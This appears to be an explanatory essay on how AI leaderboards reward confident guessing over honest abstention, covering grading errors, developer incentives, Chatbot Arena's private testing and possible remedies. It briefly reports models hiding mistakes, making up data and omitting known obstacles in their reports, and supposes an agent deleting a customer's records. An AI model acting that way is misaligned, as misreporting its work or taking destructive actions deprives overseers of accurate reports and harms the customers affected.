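A faulty answer key lowers the confidence score more than it lowers accuracy. If a model gives a right answer with 99% confidence and the key is wrong, it gets −0.98 when it should have got 1. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer has an accuracy of 95%, but if it states 100% confidence every time, its confidence score is 0.90. Ravikumar cites a review of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions.

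*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds that these errors also reappear in newer tests built from older ones, after people have started treating the old answers as settled. A model trained on such material could learn to repeat the mistakes confidently, and a leaderboard would reward it for doing so.

Automatic grading can go wrong even when the answer key is right. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies and found 40 correct answers that the software had marked wrong because the wording didn't match. They had chosen the replies partly by how the software graded them, so this isn't an estimate of the overall error rate. Correcting the 40 hardly changed their comparison between methods. An operator could start by having people check the questions that several strong models "miss" with high confidence, plus a random sample so that the review doesn't favor whatever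 those models agree on.

Long answers are harder to score because one answer can contain both true and false claims. Wu and colleagues had models attach a confidence to each step of a solution. These can be multiplied to get a confidence for the whole solution, but ten steps at 80% each then give only 11%. A model can therefore assign a suitably low confidence to a wrong solution while being overconfident about every step. Using the lowest step confidence instead gave better figures for individual steps, because training then pushed the model to identify the weakest step.

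Scoring each claim separately also lets a model improve its average by adding dozens of safe claims, such as that Paris is in France. The operator could prevent this by deciding in advance which points an answer has to settle and scoring only those. This would work better for a medical question with five things to get right than for an essay.

An agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps. When it finishes, the operator can ask it how likely the task is to have succeeded, and score that confidence in the usual way. Agent tasks take much longer to write and run than factual questions, so an agent leaderboard will have fewer items and wider margins of error.

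A final confidence also doesn't reflect what the agent did along the way. An agent that deletes a customer's records and then honestly reports a 5% chance of success scores almost exactly zero, the same as an agent that recognized the risk and stopped before changing anything. The operator would have to penalize the damage separately, or ask for the agent's confidence before each step it can't undo.

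## Why developers and leaderboard operators resist the change

Leaderboard operators can score how honestly a model reports its confidence by asking it for one extra number per question, the probability that its answer is correct, but most still rank models by accuracy. If a developer makes a model more cautious while its rivals keep guessing, the model will usually fall in those rankings.

### A game between two developers

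Suppose two developers can each release a model that guesses when unsure, getting 70 questions out of 100 right and 30 wrong, or a version that abstains, getting 60 right and none wrong. Customers read an accuracy leaderboard, so the guesser ranks higher. The developers split a market worth 10, evenly if they tie and 8 to 2 if one is ahead. Abstaining also saves a developer 2 in complaints and lost trust. These are one developer's payoffs:

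| | Rival guesses | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 | 8 |
| Abstain | 4 | 7 |

Guessing gives a better result whatever the rival does, so both guess and get 5. They would each get 7 if both abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose the leaderboard deducts a point for each wrong answer. The guesser scores 70 − 30 = 40 and the abstainer still scores 60, so the abstainer takes the larger share of the market:

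| | Rival guesses | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 5 | 2 |
| Abstain | 10 | 7 |

Abstaining now pays more in both columns. The change is stable because neither developer would gain by going back to guessing.

Abstaining can become the better choice for a developer before every customer switches to the new score. If a share s of the market reads the penalized score and the rest reads accuracy, guessing gains the developer 3(1 − s) from one group and loses 3s from the other, for a net gain of 3(1 − 2s). Abstaining saves the developer 2 by avoiding mistakes, so it is better once s is above one sixth. If avoiding mistakes saved nothing, s would have to be above one half. If it saved more than 3, abstaining would be better even when everyone reads accuracy.

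The payoffs are invented, and real models differ in what they know as well as in how often they guess. But the game suggests why one leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers might change some developers' behavior while most rankings still use accuracy. AA-Omniscience may have had this effect at Google and Z AI.

### What OpenAI advertises

Three of the four researchers who proposed open rubrics have worked at OpenAI. A year after they published the proposal, OpenAI introduced a new flagship model in a post titled *GPT-6 Astra*, which opens with scores of 98% on a hard mathematics test, 99.9% on a test of abstract puzzles and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws.

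The post's tables cover about 40 measures, none of which is an abstention rate or a calibration error. The post gives only the share of right answers on Humanity's Last Exam, though that benchmark's own published results include calibration error. One row reports hallucinations, at 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It apparently counts false claims about the model's own abilities, since the text says Astra makes these about a third as often. The post includes the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which has AA-Omniscience as a small part, but gives no separate result for AA-Omniscience. Astra led that test in September, so a bad result can't explain the omission.

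The hallucinations section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, has a single subsection, on cases that users had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for two smaller models, has the same heading. Testing on flagged cases is a good way to check whether a new model repeats known mistakes. But users can flag only the mistakes they notice, so it probably misses many confident errors on subjects they can't check.

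OpenAI does advertise lower error rates when its figures are good. In *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*, Peters reports that the company claimed 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its previous default model on questions about medicine, law and finance. *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reports a similar claim at the launch of GPT-5, which made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company had also opened a public web page listing its models' hallucination rates.

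These are real improvements, and they weaken the idea that developers see no commercial value in making fewer mistakes. But both launch claims compare a model with an older one from the same company, so OpenAI could make them without losing a leaderboard place to a rival. The claims also omit how much the models answered. A model could make half as many false claims by making half as many claims overall, and a reader would need the number of right answers and abstentions to know whether that happened.

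OpenAI also publishes some unflattering results, but these don't affect a model's place on an accuracy leaderboard. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the November system card's finding that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future.

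One company's announcements can't show how the whole industry reports its results. Anthropic, for example, has used a net score.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has no answer key. A user enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference d between their ratings:

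chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Abstaining could hurt a model's rating on leaderboards based on user votes. Suppose a model that normally wins half its votes starts to say "I don't know" on 5% of prompts and loses all of those votes. Its win rate falls to 47.5%, which lowers its rating by about 17 points. This is a pessimistic case, since users who can check the rival's answer may prefer an honest abstention to a false claim. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that these leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, but the paper doesn't measure how voters treat confidence.

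*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about how developers use the site, based on data on 2 million votes and 243 models. It reports that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. It found no private tests by academic labs. A developer could test many versions, see the ratings and publish only the best.

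Choosing the highest of several ratings also selects for luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can discard the lower rating benefits from that noise. The two sides also disagree about how much. Singh and colleagues give two figures from their simulation, about 100 points from testing 10 versions (in a summary) and about 50 points from testing 20 (in the main text). Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and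 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as new votes arrive. Arena's figure is more believable as an estimate of luck alone, but even 11 points could move a model up a place or two when four models are within 17 points of each other.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only some companies knew they could test several versions. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to test several versions if Arena had capacity. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Cohere employs many of the researchers who wrote the paper and competes on the leaderboard, while Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns* notes that some of the labs Arena ranks also pay it for private evaluations.

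New votes remove the luck from a rating, but they don't change which version the developer chose. Arena considers this selection a benefit because private tests help developers find their best models. That is true if voters reward the qualities that users need. But if voters prefer confident answers they can't check, a developer who tests 27 versions can choose the most convincing one, and new votes won't correct that.

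The Llama 4 model that Meta listed near the top of the leaderboard was a special version, different from the ordinary one that customers could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference".

Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, deals with some of these problems. A developer that lists a model before its release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If a rating is based on votes from before the release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But developers may still test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw any they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to, for example, three private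 versions at a time.

### What developers could gain by gaming a ranking

Most of the other research calculates what a developer could gain, without showing that anyone has done it. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a developer who publicly enters several copies of one model. If ten developers each enter an equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its 5 of the 14 entries give it a 36% chance.

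Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy of a model helps any developer who has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning. In their simulations, which treated Arena's January 2026 ratings as the models' true quality, some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Small rating gains can move a model up many places because the ratings are so close. The first-ranked model beat the twentieth in only 58% of votes, a rating difference of about 56 points.

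Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. The operator then caps each model's rating at the lowest rating of any model the developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer ranks copy A above copy B, and they get 1,060 and 1,080. Copy B drops to 1,060, the rating A would have had anyway, so the developer can't benefit from B's luck without having predicted it. The method can still give developers a reason to misreport the order. For example, a developer whose open model is slightly weaker than its closed one might rank the open model first, so that an unlucky result for the closed model can't lower the open model's place among open models.

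Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculate how many parts of a test a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They assume that training on a part gives a perfect score there and changes nothing else, which makes cheating easier than it would really be. The table shows the number needed for the median model:

| How the leaderboard combines the parts | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
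|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Average win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

An average score is easy to raise because a large gain on one subject can make up for weakness on several others. A win rate counts only how many rivals a model beats on each subject, so a higher score on a subject where the model already ranks first doesn't improve its win rate.

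HELM started with the average win rate but used average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Its operators explained that a model's win rate changes when other models join or leave the comparison, and that tiny differences in score can change it a lot. Both reasons are sensible, but the new rule is easier to manipulate. An operator who adopts a penalty for wrong answers will face similar choices about how to combine subjects.

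*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) combines a theory of competition with data on what developers did. In its model, each developer divides its investment between capabilities such as coding and mathematics to win more comparisons. Further investment in one capability brings diminishing gains, so under some conditions trailing developers catch up.

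The data fit that prediction. On Arena, when a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in one category, its next release typically improved by 4.8 points more in that category. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's advantage over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and its advantage over the 50th fell by 66%. Developers kept some of their own strengths, so their models weren't becoming interchangeable. Raman and colleagues don't claim that leaderboards caused any of this, and developers might well have caught up without them.

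Abstaining lowers a model's rank more when the leaderboard is crowded, whatever caused the crowding. If the gaps between models halve, a developer whose model loses 17 points by abstaining falls about twice as many places. The same model of competition also suggests a remedy, since developers have more reason to invest in a capability when it counts for more in the ranking. But none of the eight Arena categories that Raman and colleagues analyzed measures calibration.

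### What operators and their readers want

People read leaderboards to find out quickly which model is best. A chart with a different winner at each penalty is more informative but harder to put in a headline. When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena didn't allow tied ranks, even though the margins of error it published overlapped.

Operators also want to compare new models with old ones. They can recalculate penalized scores from stored replies if their graders recorded abstentions separately. To collect stated confidences, they have to run the models again, which costs money and may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn a model. Publishing scores from both the old and new methods would help, but the new series would have little history for the first year or two.

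An operator who earns money from developers has another reason for caution, because changing a scoring rule will move some customers down the ranking. There is no direct evidence that this has stopped Arena or anyone else from changing a rule. There are also obstacles besides commercial pressure, since no major forecasting contest is known to use the lotteries that reward honest reports.

Chatbots may guess because users like confident answers. That is plausible, but so was the idea that the Weather Channel made odd forecasts to please the public, and it needs direct evidence. An experiment could show people a confident wrong answer and an honest abstention, ask which they prefer, and ask again after they learn the truth. If people changed their minds, a leaderboard could collect votes after users learn the truth.

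### American exams dropped their guessing penalties

Opponents of penalizing wrong answers can point to school exams. The College Board used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a five-option question on the Advanced Placement exams and the SAT. It ended the deduction for Advanced Placement in 2011 and for the SAT in 2016. For the SAT, it said that simpler scoring would encourage students to give their best answer to every question.

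The old penalty did little to discourage guessing. With a quarter of a point deducted for each wrong answer, the threshold for answering was a 0.25/1.25, or 20%, chance of being right, which is the same as the chance from a random guess among five options. A student who could rule out one option had a 25% chance and would gain a sixteenth of a point on average by guessing. Students who left such questions blank lost points on average, so the exam partly measured their willingness to take a risk. Without the penalty, the best strategy for everyone is to answer every question, which is easy to explain.

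That is a good argument for using accuracy to measure knowledge, as long as everyone knows they should guess. It applies to AI models too, as we can see from the runs in which Kalai and colleagues told models to guess.

But people rely on a chatbot's answers, and many can't tell which ones are guesses, whereas nobody relies on a student's exam answers. A leaderboard that helps people choose a chatbot therefore has to measure how well models avoid false answers, even though the SAT doesn't have to do this for students. It could report accuracy from a run in which every model must guess, and a separate score from a run in which models may abstain or state their confidence.

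### Who could make the change last

Leaderboard operators can act fastest. Where a grader already separates wrong answers from abstentions, as SimpleQA's does, publishing both takes almost no extra work. An operator that runs its own tests, like Artificial Analysis, doesn't need developers to agree. An organizer can also replace a flawed rule quickly, as CDC did after Bracher criticized it. But CDC is a government agency that sells nothing to the teams, and a commercial operator that changes the rule alone may lose readers to a simpler ranking.

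Large buyers may have more influence over developers. A hospital group can test models on its own questions, choose a penalty that fits the harm from a mistake, and buy the model that does best, without having to persuade the public to read a different leaderboard. In the two-developer game, customers like this need to make up only one sixth of the market to make abstaining worthwhile. They could also write penalties for errors into their contracts, which would make guessing less attractive even to a developer who is trying to lead on accuracy. However, a developer might sell them a cautious version and leave the public one as it was.

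Journals and conferences could require papers that report accuracy to report wrong answers and abstentions too. This would take little effort, and it would make reporting these figures normal among researchers. The requirement wouldn't apply to launch posts, which companies publish themselves.

Regulators could reach those by requiring the same counts for the version that customers use. The Llama 4 episode shows why the version matters. Regulators should require disclosure rather than choose an official penalty, because medical questions and pub quizzes need different penalties, and a single official test would give every developer the same target to train on. New rules would also take much longer than a change by a leaderboard operator.

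Developers could also agree among themselves to reward restraint. In the original game, a developer who breaks such an agreement gains 1 in the current round, getting 8 instead of 7. If the rival then guesses in every round after that, the developer loses 2 in each of them. A developer therefore has no reason to break the agreement if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. That isn't a demanding condition for companies that release several models a year.

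Noticing when someone breaks the agreement is harder. A rise in accuracy could come from more knowledge or from more guessing, and rivals can't tell which from accuracy alone. A new company could also stay outside the agreement and take first place by guessing. A promise to publish the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for every released model would be much easier to check than a promise to guess less. It would also give large buyers the figures to apply their own penalties, even if some developers never joined.
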